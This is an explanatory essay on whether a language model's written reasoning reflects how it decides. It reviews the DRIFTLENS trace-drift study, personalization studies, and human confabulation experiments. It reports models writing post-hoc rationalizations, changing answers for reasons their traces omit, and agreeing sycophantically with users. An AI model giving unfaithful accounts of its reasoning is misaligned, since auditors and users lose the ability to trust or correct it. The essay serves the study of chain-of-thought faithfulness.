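# Do changes in a model's stated reasoning reflect changes in how it decides?

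## What can change when a model is told about its user

Many current large language models write out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give an answer. Developers and auditors read these traces to find out why a model answered as it did. Companies also personalize their assistants by storing facts about each user and giving the model those facts along with the user's question. When such a fact changes the trace, readers cannot tell from the trace alone whether the model is reaching its answer in a different way or only wording its reasons differently.

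Suppose an employee asks a model whether to make a formal complaint against a manager who took credit for the employee's report. When the question comes alone, the model writes reasoning steps about legal risk: what evidence exists, what company policy requires, and whether a complaint could lead to retaliation. When the line "I use a wheelchair" is added before the same question, the steps are about how hurtful the episode must have been and who could offer support.

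This example is hypothetical. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which compares traces with and without personal details, uses a workplace dispute as its example of a shift that should not happen. The wheelchair line is one of the self-descriptions it places before questions. Whether the employee uses a wheelchair is irrelevant to a dispute over credit for a report, but it would matter in a dispute over step-free access to the office, and the reasoning steps should then change.

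### How the detail reaches the model

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Its apparent memory is text that the surrounding software has saved and adds to the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts writing. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, dates ChatGPT's memory feature to April 2024, when the assistant began to save notes during a chat, usually on a cue such as "remember". A year later OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and compiles what seems useful. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones".

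In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published parts of the summary that ChatGPT then kept about him and included in every new chat. It covered his home town, programming languages, cooking and fondness for pelicans. When he asked for a picture of a dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a sign he had not asked for, reading "Half Moon Bay", the name of his home town.

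Users rarely ask for this information to be stored. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) searched the messages that triggered 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users for phrases like "remember" or "note that", and found an explicit request behind only 4% of the entries. Health was the most common subject among entries containing specially protected personal data.

Products differ in whether they would store the wheelchair detail. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude leaves health out of its memory unless the user turns a setting on. ChatGPT can store sensitive facts that a user has shared, but it selects what seems relevant to each response, so it might not use the wheelchair detail when answering a question about credit for a report. An experimenter who always inserts the line learns what a model does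 with the detail, but not how often a product would supply it. Users cannot easily check whether the detail reached the model, either. OpenAI warns in *Memory in ChatGPT* that the sources listed under a response "may not show every factor" behind it.

### Writing a trace one token at a time

Once the line is in the prompt, the model processes it like any other text. The text arrives as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model computes over the whole sequence and produces one more token, the software appends that token, and the longer sequence goes back in as input. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

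S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where S(0) is the prompt, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". Picking a token usually involves a random draw, so one prompt can yield two different traces with no personal detail involved at all.

Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. They would write down intermediate results and leave most of the calculation off the board. They might also use abbreviations that mean something only to them, and a visitor who read the board as an essay could easily misunderstand it.

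The same point applies to a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program calculates each number from all the earlier ones, so it needs the first five to get 42, but few people would call those five numbers an explanation of how it got 42. The program would work just as well if it added 10 to every number it wrote down and subtracted 10 whenever it read one back, but then anyone who took the written numbers at face value would be misled.

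A model's reasoning trace is part of its computation, and people also read it as a report on that computation. Suppose the model has written "the employee needs to feel heard". That sentence is now input to every later token, and it can push the advice towards a quiet conversation and away from a complaint. It can still be a poor account of why the model gave that advice, since it leaves out what made the model write it.

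A single trace can therefore contain both real reasoning and rationalization, which means producing reasons to fit a decision that something else has already settled. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) usefully contrasts rationalization with reasoning that the model actually uses to reach the answer, but one step in a trace can change the advice while the next three only add justification for it. Better answers don't prove that the content of the steps caused the improvement. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that a longer trace also gives the model more computation, and that the gain may come from that computation or from hidden processing that the trace helps to organize.

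The kind of trace also affects how to interpret a change in it. A model writes a prompted trace when someone asks it to think step by step. A native trace comes from a model trained to reason before answering. If that training rewards only the final answer, the steps can take any form that helps reach it. Some providers show users only a summarized trace, which is a shortened version of the native one, so a change in the summary could come from the summarizing.

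### The text, the answer and the computation

Three things can differ between the two versions of the workplace question. The text of the reasoning is the easiest to see, and it is about legal risk in one version and emotional support in the other. The final answer may also change, say from "file a complaint" to "talk to your manager first", or it may stay the same. The third is the internal computation, the numbers (called activations) that the network calculates as it processes text.

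A model decides differently when the part of its computation that determines its advice has changed. A change in activations isn't enough to show this, because activations differ whenever the prompt differs, even by a comma. One way to check is to look at what the advice depends on. For example, without the wheelchair line, the model might recommend a complaint only if the employee has emails to prove authorship. If the emails no longer matter once the line is there, the model is deciding differently, even if it recommends a complaint both times.

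The detail can reach the answer by more than one path. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explainable AI for mobile networks, writes the probability of a trace and an answer as a product of two terms. With the question as q, the personal detail as d, the trace as t and the answer as y, the product becomes

p(t, y | q, d) = p(t | q, d) × p(y | q, d, t)

The first term is the probability that the model writes that trace, and the second is the probability that it gives that answer given that trace. Both are conditional on the detail about the user. The detail can change the reasoning steps, which then change the answer. It can also change the answer directly, because the line about the wheelchair is still in the input when the model writes its advice.

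There is another path inside the network that the formula does not show. While processing the prompt, before writing the first step, the model may already have computed a leaning towards the quiet conversation, which then shapes both the steps and the advice. Only tokens pass from one round to the next, but the leaning can last because the prompt stays in the input and the model gets the same internal result from it each time.

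*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) draws similar paths as graphs, with an instruction in place of the wheelchair line. In a causal chain, the instruction affects the answer only through the trace. With a common cause, the instruction affects both the trace and the answer, but the trace doesn't affect the answer. With full connection, the instruction affects both, and the trace also affects the answer. Under isolation, neither the instruction nor the trace affects the answer, which comes from the question alone or from chance.

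### What each case would mean for a reader

If the reasoning in the trace causes the change in advice, the line about the wheelchair leads the model to write about support, and those steps lead it to advise a quiet conversation. Replacing them with the earlier legal steps would then change the advice back to a complaint. Someone relying on the trace could see what changed the answer and correct it by correcting the steps.

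The model may instead decide first and write the trace afterwards. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer that is fixed before the trace begins. Here the wheelchair line tips the model towards the quiet conversation at the outset, and the model then writes the steps about support because they suit that advice. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) treats a trace with this structure as closer to an explanation of a hidden belief than to reasoning. The trace is still useful to an auditor, since the steps changed along with the advice and their change is a symptom of the changed decision. But the trace is the wrong thing to repair, because a developer who trained the model to write about legal risk again might fix the text and leave the advice as it was.

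Sometimes only the wording changes. The model opens with a sympathetic remark and uses warmer words, but it gives the same advice, and the same considerations would change that advice. An auditor would be wrong to report that the decision changed. The employee may still have a fair complaint, because they asked about a stolen report and the model offered sympathy about a wheelchair.

The most worrying case is one where the answer changes and the trace doesn't show why. Both traces go through evidence, policy and retaliation in the same order, but one ends in "file a complaint" and the other in "let it go". The wheelchair is then an unmentioned influence, a factor that changes the decision without appearing in the stated reasons. Comparing the two traces would not reveal it, and the employee would have a sensible-looking argument and no reason to doubt it.

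Real responses may not fit just one of these. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) has a category for partial mediation, in which an answer depends partly on the trace and partly bypasses it. It therefore often makes sense to ask how much of the detail's effect went through the written steps.

### Faithfulness, and the tools for looking inside

Readers hope that a model's stated reasoning has a property usually called faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, under which an explanation is faithful when it matches the model's true reasoning process. A trace is therefore faithful to the degree that it states the factors that produced the answer. Faithfulness is separate from plausibility, which is whether the steps convince a reader, as they did in the argument that ended in "let it go."

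Zaman and Srivastava also distinguish unfaithful traces from incomplete ones. A network's computation is spread over a great many numbers, so any account of it in sentences leaves things out. If the wheelchair line prompted a step about support, and that step changed the advice, then a trace that never mentions the wheelchair omits something true without stating anything false. How serious the omission is depends on the reader's purpose. Someone checking whether disability affected the advice needs to know that the wheelchair line prompted the step. A mention proves little by itself, since a model can write "the user is a wheelchair user" and then not use that fact.

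A trace also differs from an explanation requested after the answer. When Willison asked ChatGPT why it had added the sign, it replied that the sign matched the setting of the photo and that Willison had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay. The reply may well be right, given what was in the stored summary, but it cannot have influenced the picture, which already existed. A trace comes before the answer and so can influence it, as *CRAFT* notes. That order doesn't guarantee any influence, because the model may already have decided before writing the first step.

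To find out when a decision forms, researchers have to look at the activations. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read one piece of information from the activations, such as whether the model is going to recommend a complaint. A probe can show that the information is present before the trace begins, but *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) cautions that its presence does not prove that it causes anything.

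Steering tests whether a chosen direction in a model's activations affects what it writes, by adding that direction while the model runs. If adding a direction for "file a complaint" changes the advice, and the written reasoning changes to match, that is evidence that the direction helps produce both.

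## Comparing the written reasoning with and without personal details

Anyone who can use a model can compare its reasoning traces with and without a personal detail, whereas few auditors can read its activations. Fang and colleagues measured the difference between such traces with DRIFTLENS, published in July 2026. They found that adding a single line about the user, chosen to be irrelevant to the question, shifted the traces of all four models they tested. An earlier version, *SYMBOLICDRIFT*, used 13 categories of detail, compared with ten in the later one, and reported drift 20 to 80% above each model's normal variation.

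### Turning a trace into a row of labels

The method needs questions that require judgment but whose answers shouldn't depend on who is asking. Fang and colleagues drew candidate questions from seven public sources on careers, ethics, money, law, medicine and everyday dilemmas. A language model discarded simple lookups and questions tied to the asker's circumstances, and three human annotators rated the rest. All three agreed on 422 questions.

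A detail can be irrelevant to one question and relevant to another, so annotators also checked the pairings. The researchers removed the 13% in which annotators thought the detail might matter. One rejected pairing put "I describe myself as conventionally attractive" before a question about how to spend one's time if a machine took over one's job but the salary continued. Attractiveness seems to have little bearing on that question, which suggests how uncertain such judgments are.

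Each model answered with and without an added first line. The lines came from categories such as age, occupation, education and disability. Besides the wheelchair line, they included "I have a PhD" and "I am tall". The prompt included an instruction to write numbered reasoning steps and then an answer.

Another model, Qwen3-235B, then labeled each step with the value it expressed. It chose from a list that the researchers call an ontology, with four root categories and 11 subcategories:

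- Social values concern conduct between people and fairness between groups.
- Practical values concern carrying out tasks.
- Protective values concern preventing harm.
- Personal values concern feelings and inner experience.

In the workplace example, a step about retaliation would probably count as Protective and a step about how hurtful the episode was as Personal.

The method turns each trace into a row of labels. The row from the trace without a personal detail is the baseline, and the method measures how much the row from the trace with the detail differs from it. Nobody has to decide which reasoning is correct, because the method compares each model only with itself.

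### Two ways to score the difference

The first score uses dynamic time warping (DTW), a technique for lining up two sequences that may run at different speeds. It matches the labels of one row to the labels of the other in order, and one label may match several neighbors in the other row. Each match between different labels costs 1 and each match between identical labels costs 0. The score is the lowest total cost of any alignment, divided by the length of the longer row:

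DTW = min over alignments π of Σ c(vᵢ, uⱼ) / max(n, m)

Here v₁ … vₙ is the baseline row, u₁ … uₘ is the row with the personal detail, and c is the cost of a match.

The second score, called SRI for Sequence Recurrence Index, is the average of two parts:

SRI = ½ × ED / max(n, m) + ½ × D

ED is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one row into the other. D ignores order and compares how often each label occurs. If h is the share of each label in the baseline, h′ the share in the other row, and h̄ the average of the two, then

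D = √[ (½ KL(h‖h̄) + ½ KL(h′‖h̄)) / ln 2 ]

where KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q) measures how far one set of shares is from another. Both scores run from 0, for no difference, to 1.

Suppose the baseline for the workplace question is Protective, Protective, Practical. The model writes about evidence of wrongdoing, then about retaliation, then about how to file the complaint. With the wheelchair line, the row becomes Personal, Protective, Practical. (DRIFTLENS compares subcategories, but root categories keep the example short.)

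Only the first pair of labels differs, so the best alignment costs 1 and DTW is 1/3, or about 0.33. The edit distance is also 1, since one substitution is enough, and the first part of SRI is 1/3 as well. The second part depends on the shares:

| Label | Baseline | With the detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Practical | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Personal | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

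For the baseline, KL is 2/3 × ln(4/3) ≈ 0.192. Practical adds nothing because its share equals the average. For the other row, KL is 1/3 × ln 2 + 1/3 × ln(2/3) ≈ 0.096. The mean of the two is 0.144, dividing by ln 2 gives 0.208, and the square root of that is 0.456. So

SRI = ½ × 0.333 + ½ × 0.456 ≈ 0.39

The two scores can give different results. If the second trace had only two steps, Protective then Practical, DTW would be 0 because the single Protective step can match both Protective steps in the baseline, but SRI would be above 0 because one step is missing.

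### How far the traces moved

Two runs of the same prompt already produce different traces, so a raw score means little. Fang and colleagues therefore measured drift with nothing added, which they call the noise floor, and looked for drift above it. They also tried two comparison conditions. One added text with no content, such as "Hi.", "Uh," or a few dots. The other added short accounts of major life events, such as a divorce or the death of a spouse, which they expected to change the reasoning a lot. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results fell into three tiers:

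| Added text | DTW above noise floor | SRI above noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| No content | 11.3% (not significant) | 9.5% (not significant) |
| Personal detail | 30 to 50% | 20 to 35% |
| Major life event | 77.8% | 51.1% |

Life events had less effect on Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, raising DTW by 23.2% and SRI by 17.8%. Text without content again made no significant difference.

Reasoning traces differ from one another even without a personal detail. If adding one raises DTW by 30 to 50%, between two thirds and three quarters of the total difference would have been there anyway.

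To compare models, the researchers used an effect size, d, which is the rise in average drift divided by the spread of the scores when nothing is added. Across the ten categories of personal detail, d on the SRI score ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.77 to 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was smaller for DeepSeek-R1 (0.37 to 0.49) and GPT-OSS-120B (0.35 to 0.49). Drift was significantly above the noise floor for every category on every model.

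That is solid evidence of an average shift, but we can infer little from it about any one pair of traces. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a trace with a personal detail would show more drift than a trace without one about 60% of the time at d = 0.35 and 76% of the time at d = 0.98, compared with 50% by chance. An auditor who sees one employee's trace change after the wheelchair line is added would need many runs of both versions to tell whether the line caused the change.

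Lines about disability or about being transgender or cisgender usually changed the reasoning traces most. Physical traits and appearance also ranked fairly high for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-4B, while age and education tended to rank lower. But each category mixes different kinds of statements. The disability category includes "I use a wheelchair" and "I am in constant pain", but also "I do not have a disability" and "I have no health issues", so a high average for the category doesn't show whether models react to disability or to any mention of the subject.

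### Doubts about the comparison

The biggest gap in the design is that Fang and colleagues never tested a meaningful but irrelevant sentence that wasn't about the user's identity, such as "The library closes at six on Fridays." The neutral lines have no meaning, so perhaps any meaningful sentence would have changed the traces about as much as the personal ones did. The life events don't settle this, because they are several sentences long and describe the user in the third person, while most personal details are one short sentence in the first person. Length alone might explain part of the difference between those two tiers.

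Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, did include a meaningful control, though they studied responses in a debate, not reasoning traces. They gave Qwen3 235B a 136-word description of Washington DC, about as long as their user profiles, and had another model judge whether the response was more open to the user's position than one written without the added text. If the text had no effect, the figure would be about 50%. With the Washington text, the response was judged more open in 46.4% of cases when the user had agreed with the model and 50.0% when the user had disagreed. With one or two sentences of demographic facts about the user, the figures were 74.3% and 83.5%. So facts about a person had an effect that a longer neutral text didn't. This makes it more likely that DRIFTLENS also detected a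 reaction to personal information, but this evidence comes from one model, on a different task, with a different measure.

People don't usually say "I use a wheelchair" before asking about a stolen report unless they think it matters. DRIFTLENS puts the line directly before the question, where it can look like something the employee chose to mention. A human adviser might well wonder whether the manager treats disabled staff badly. A memory system that labels the same fact as stored background gives a weaker hint that it matters, and the model may respond to it differently.

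The labels are less reliable than the main text suggests. Fang and colleagues write that different models agreed on more than 83% of labels on average, but their appendix gives 79.8%, 77.5% and 75.0% for the three pairs of models, which averages about 77%. That is still far better than the 34 to 48% they got before revising the definitions. Qwen3-235B, which did all the labeling for the experiments, gave the same label 91% of the time when it labeled the same steps twice. One of the researchers checked 100 of its labels and agreed with 95. Random labeling errors should raise the noise floor as well as the measured drift, so they are unlikely to have created the effect. Systematic errors would be worse, because if the model tended to label any step that mentions the user "Personal", the drift score would count the mention as a change of values.

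The researchers also tested the definitions by having them rewritten, and the models gave the same labels 80 to 89% of the time. The researchers describe the rewritten definitions as semantically equivalent, but the versions in the appendix are not. "Practical" originally covers concrete tasks like scheduling and filing, while the rewrite covers universal verdicts about right and wrong. If the labels barely change when the definitions change this much, the models may be relying on the category names rather than the definitions.

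All four root definitions also exclude judgments about whether a claim is true or valid, and these judgments matter for advice. For example, the step "the emails prove who wrote the report" might decide whether the model recommends a complaint, but it doesn't clearly fit any category, and the labeler can mark it as unmapped.

Two examples in the appendix show how poorly the labels can match the text. In the first, a user asks how to gently suggest to a man with thinning hair that he shave his head. When the user adds "I have a distinctive nose", the model begins its reasoning with the nose and ends by suggesting a compliment about the man's "unique features", as if the nose were his. Only one of the three labels changes. In the second, a user asks whether it was wrong to ask a neighbor if her African children were adopted. Without personal details, the model calls the question intrusive in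 its reasoning and answers yes. With "I describe myself as conventionally attractive", it still calls the question intrusive but answers "No, you were not necessarily wrong". All three labels change, from cultural respect to emotional connection, although the last step makes much the same point as before.

The second example is more troubling because the written steps still support the old answer and none of them mentions the user's looks. The user's looks may have influenced the answer anyway, or the change may be due to chance. A single pair of responses can't rule out that the model would sometimes have answered no without that detail.

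Fang and colleagues could have checked how often this happens by counting changed answers. Instead, they inspected answers by hand and report that these often remained plausible, but a changed answer can still be plausible. They also scored the numbered steps they had prompted for rather than native traces, even for DeepSeek-R1, which produces them. A model told to write numbered steps may give neat reasons that it wouldn't write otherwise.

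They claim in the introduction that stored context changes what a model says and also "how it reasons". In the limitations section, they write more carefully that DRIFTLENS measures expressed reasoning and "not hidden model cognition". The second description fits the evidence. The experiment shows that personal details change the values that models write about, but it doesn't show whether the models decide differently or just justify the same decision differently.

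### Do the answers change?

Changed answers are easier to count when each question has a correct answer. Several of the same researchers used such questions in an earlier study, *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). They gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, in which each question describes a short scenario and the test-taker picks the emotion the person in it most likely feels. They removed nine of the 42 questions because annotators thought the right answer might vary with the reader's background. They ran the test with and without a user profile in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Each profile had an advantaged version, with money and good connections, and a disadvantaged one.

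Scores changed significantly for 11 of the 15 models, and most fell. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from 90.9% to 80.1% with advantaged profiles and 77.4% with disadvantaged ones. Llama 3.2 90B lost about 20 points with either type of profile, while GPT-OSS 20B gained about six. The scenarios describe other people, whose feelings don't depend on the user's income, and some of these answers are wrong because the prompt included a profile.

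Any long, irrelevant text might distract a model, so the drop may not all come from who the user is. The two versions of each profile help separate these effects. Adding a profile lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by about 11 points, and making the user disadvantaged lowered it by nearly three more. DeepSeek-R1's score fell by about three points and then five. Distraction could explain the first drop, but it is harder for it to explain the second, since the two versions have the same structure. Small differences deserve caution, though, because only 33 questions are left and each is worth about three points, yet the table marks a half-point drop for one model as significant.

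The researchers also read traces from reasoning models on questions they got wrong. Apart from GPT-OSS, most of the models used the profile in their reasoning and often gave it too much weight. In those cases the trace showed a likely cause of the mistake. But the researchers didn't read traces from correct answers, where the models may have discussed the profile just as often. If so, a mention of the profile in the trace would be a poor sign that the decision had changed.

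A better test would score both the trace and the answer on every question, to show how often each changes without the other. *DRIFTLENS* scores how far traces drift and rates some answers for helpfulness, but it doesn't count how many answers changed. *The Personalization Trap* counts changed answers but doesn't score traces.

The effect is much larger when the personal detail is an opinion on the subject of the question. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models user profiles that stated, for example, a strong preference for one school of philosophy and contempt for another. The models then answered neutral questions about a philosopher, such as how important Hegel is. When the researchers reversed the stated preference, 94.8% of responses switched sides.

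This is strong evidence that the stated preference caused the slant, because only the preference changed. It isn't evidence about irrelevant traits, such as using a wheelchair, because an employee who writes "I think formal complaints are for cowards" has taken a side on the question. The figure probably isn't a rate for ordinary questions either, since the analysis started from queries that had already drawn overly agreeable responses.

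Wang and colleagues also found changes that affected only the wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained to a retired police officer what GDP measures, then added an unnecessary comparison to how crime statistics measure a city's safety. The explanation itself was the same one anybody would get. In other cases, personal details made the content worse. A profile lowered accuracy on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge by up to 4.3%, and it narrowed the advice that models gave. For example, a model asked about common kinds of side income was less likely to mention consulting and other better-paid work to people in poor health.

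To measure this narrowing, the researchers collected all the options that came up across 50 user profiles and had a language model mark which ones would be useful to each user. Responses covered an average of 81.3% of the useful options without a profile and 43.5% with one. Someone who reads only the shorter list can't tell what is missing, and human raters' usefulness scores barely changed, going from 4.6 to 4.5 out of 5.

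In the same study, researchers told models to consider first whether they needed the user's profile to answer the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 then mostly stopped mentioning the user's background, but its advice stayed almost as narrow as before, so an auditor who checked only for personal references would have thought the problem nearly solved. Its score for avoiding irrelevant personal references, where 100 means none, rose from 15.6 to 91.0. Its coverage of useful options rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%, compared with 83.0% when it had no user information.

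Kelley and Riedl tried to separate changes in tone from changes in substance by adding randomly chosen user profiles to several kinds of question across nine models. A judge model compared each response with one written without a profile. The effects depended on what the user was asking for. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the response with a profile was more emotionally validating in 63.8% of comparisons and less direct in 68.3%. It put more blame on the user in 50.3%, almost exactly what chance would give, so the profiles made the responses gentler without shifting the verdict in a consistent direction.

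On personal advice questions, the profile made models more willing to challenge how the user saw the problem. The response with a profile was the more accepting one in only 26.8% of comparisons. In debates, the profile made models more open to the user's position in 70.4% of comparisons. However, the judge assessed openness by looking for hedging words like "might" and "perhaps", which can change without any change of position. When the researchers counted actual reversals in ten-round debates, a profile alone did not significantly increase them. Reversals became more common when the user's arguments drew heavily on personal experience, but this also changed the arguments themselves.

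No simple rule for reading traces fits all these results. A personal detail can change the wording without changing the verdict, as in the Reddit cases, or change the answer to a question that has nothing to do with the user, as in the emotion test. On the personal advice questions that Kelley and Riedl used, the profile made responses gentler in tone but more likely to challenge the user, so an auditor can't assume that a gentler tone means a more lenient judgment.

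### Proper and improper adaptation

Users want some of these changes from a personalized assistant, for example when the employee's dispute is about step-free access to the office. A drift score can't show whether a change is appropriate, so Fang and colleagues had to choose irrelevant details in advance.

A personal detail justifies a change in the reasoning if it changes what a good answer would be. Relevance to the topic isn't enough. A user's dislike of Hegel is relevant to a question about Hegel, but it doesn't affect how important Hegel was. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this test to agreement, counting it as a failure only when the model goes along with a claim it should have corrected or qualified.

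The study tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular fictional user. Adding that user's profile raised the rate of improper agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered the rate. The small effect of another user's profile complicates the findings from DRIFTLENS, but the two studies measure different things. A personal detail might change which values a model writes about without making it agree with more false claims.

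Whether personalization seems appropriate can depend on how much the evaluator knows about the user. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), evaluators who could not see the user's profile preferred the response written without it in 62.5% of comparisons. When they saw the real profile, that fell to 54.8%, still slightly more than half. Some personalization that looks needless to an outsider evidently makes sense for the user. Personalization helped most when the right response depended on the user and the conversation had not yet revealed enough about them.

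Tone is harder to judge because people want different things from it. Wang and colleagues point out that adapting to a user's emotional state may be welcome in a companionship app and out of place in a factual answer. The employee with the stolen report might appreciate a kind opening sentence, but would have good reason to object if it replaced the advice about evidence and retaliation.

The wheelchair could matter to that dispute. If the manager takes credit only for disabled colleagues' work, the employee may have a discrimination claim, and a good adviser might ask about it. Adding this question would make the trace differ from the baseline, but so would replacing the legal steps with sympathy. To tell these changes apart, an auditor has to read the steps and know enough about employment disputes to judge the advice.

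## How people explain choices they did not make

A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its answer, and psychologists have long had the same doubt about people. To test it, they set up a choice whose influences they know, then ask the person to explain what they chose. In some experiments they also secretly swap the choice for another, and people explain a choice they never made.

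### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the most famous of these tests, two supposed consumer surveys originally designed to influence people's opinions of clothing by changing how it smelled. The smell had no effect, but the position of the clothes did.

In one survey, 52 passersby said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. A second survey, with 378 people and four different nightgowns, also showed a preference for the right.

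When interviewers asked people to explain their choice among identical pairs of stockings, nobody mentioned position. Asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson don't report how often people gave each reason. They mention knit, sheerness and weave as examples of plausible reasons for liking a pair of stockings, but none of these could make one pair better than an identical one.

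The shoppers' explanations may have been true but incomplete. Nisbett and Wilson guess that shoppers looked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the later items. If the last pair then seemed softer to someone, "it felt softer" would correctly describe one step towards the choice, leaving out only what made the pair feel softer. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues more generally that skeptics who rely on the stockings study have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

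Embarrassment is less likely to explain the results of their memory experiment. They had 81 students memorize pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, learning the related pair raised the average share of students who gave the expected answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

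Any one of those students may have been right about the reason they gave. If 10% would have given the expected answer anyway, then about half of those who gave it didn't need the word pair, and perhaps they did think of Tide because their mothers used it. The experiment shows that the students as a group left out a cause, but not which students did.

People also report influences that weren't there. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the excerpt, but 86% of those who had read the description said it added to the impact. The question may have encouraged that answer, since it drew attention to the description and readers could guess that the researchers thought it mattered.

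Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't infer from their results how often people are wrong in daily life. They admitted that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

### Reasons that anyone could have guessed

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their own choices much as they would explain a stranger's, by consulting a shared theory about what usually causes what. Someone who says "I liked the people" after a party may have asked why anyone enjoys a party, then checked that none of their enemies had been there. If the theory happens to fit, the explanation is correct, but even then the person hasn't observed the cause.

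Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counseling job at a crisis center. The researchers varied five facts: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether she had superb grades, whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed the effects from one-line descriptions of the facts.

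The table shows how closely the readers' reports matched the outsiders' guesses and the true effects. A correlation of 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
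| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows that grades ought to count, but the outsiders were just as accurate (0.98). On the other ratings, both groups were wrong in similar ways. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who knows only the general situation.

That is a good standard, but this experiment is a weak test of it. Each correlation compares averages for only five facts, so one odd result can change it a lot. Because each woman read only one version of the file, the researchers could not measure what had swayed any particular reader. On intelligence, the outsiders were so accurate that anyone could hardly have done better. Critics who reanalyzed the data found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes.

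### Swapping the chosen face

To show that a person's reason is false, researchers need a choice that the reason can't explain. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to produce such choices in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph. When the participant pointed to one face, the experimenter slid over a picture of the other. The participant picked it up and explained why they had chosen it.

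Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, even though the researchers counted any sign that something seemed wrong. Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly specific questions, and finally explained the trick. Anyone who then claimed to have noticed something could look through the photographs and pick out the swapped ones. Even when the researchers counted people who also picked out the wrong photographs, the total was no more than 26%.

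The later detections depended heavily on how the researchers asked. They would have recorded only one of them if they had stopped after asking whether anything had seemed odd. Participants were also overconfident. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice if someone swapped their choices this way.

Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. Some of the explanations were plainly confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. For example, someone who had chosen a blond woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. The idea that people confabulate comes partly from research on split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) credit that research with suggesting that people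 are often blind to the thoughts and feelings behind a decision.

Other explanations fitted the face the participant had originally chosen, not the photograph in their hand. One person, looking at a solemn face, said they had chosen her because she smiled. So people could remember the real reason for a choice without noticing that they had the wrong picture. Many explanations were too general to classify because they would have suited either face.

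Johansson and colleagues had independent raters compare people's explanations for swapped choices with explanations for choices that had not been swapped. The raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations. A reader could not have identified the false explanations by how confident they sounded.

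The explanations averaged fewer than 40 characters, however, which left little room for differences. Even if true and false explanations sound alike, the ordinary ones may still be true. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is the norm, but their experiment can't establish this because they know an explanation is false only when they have swapped the face.

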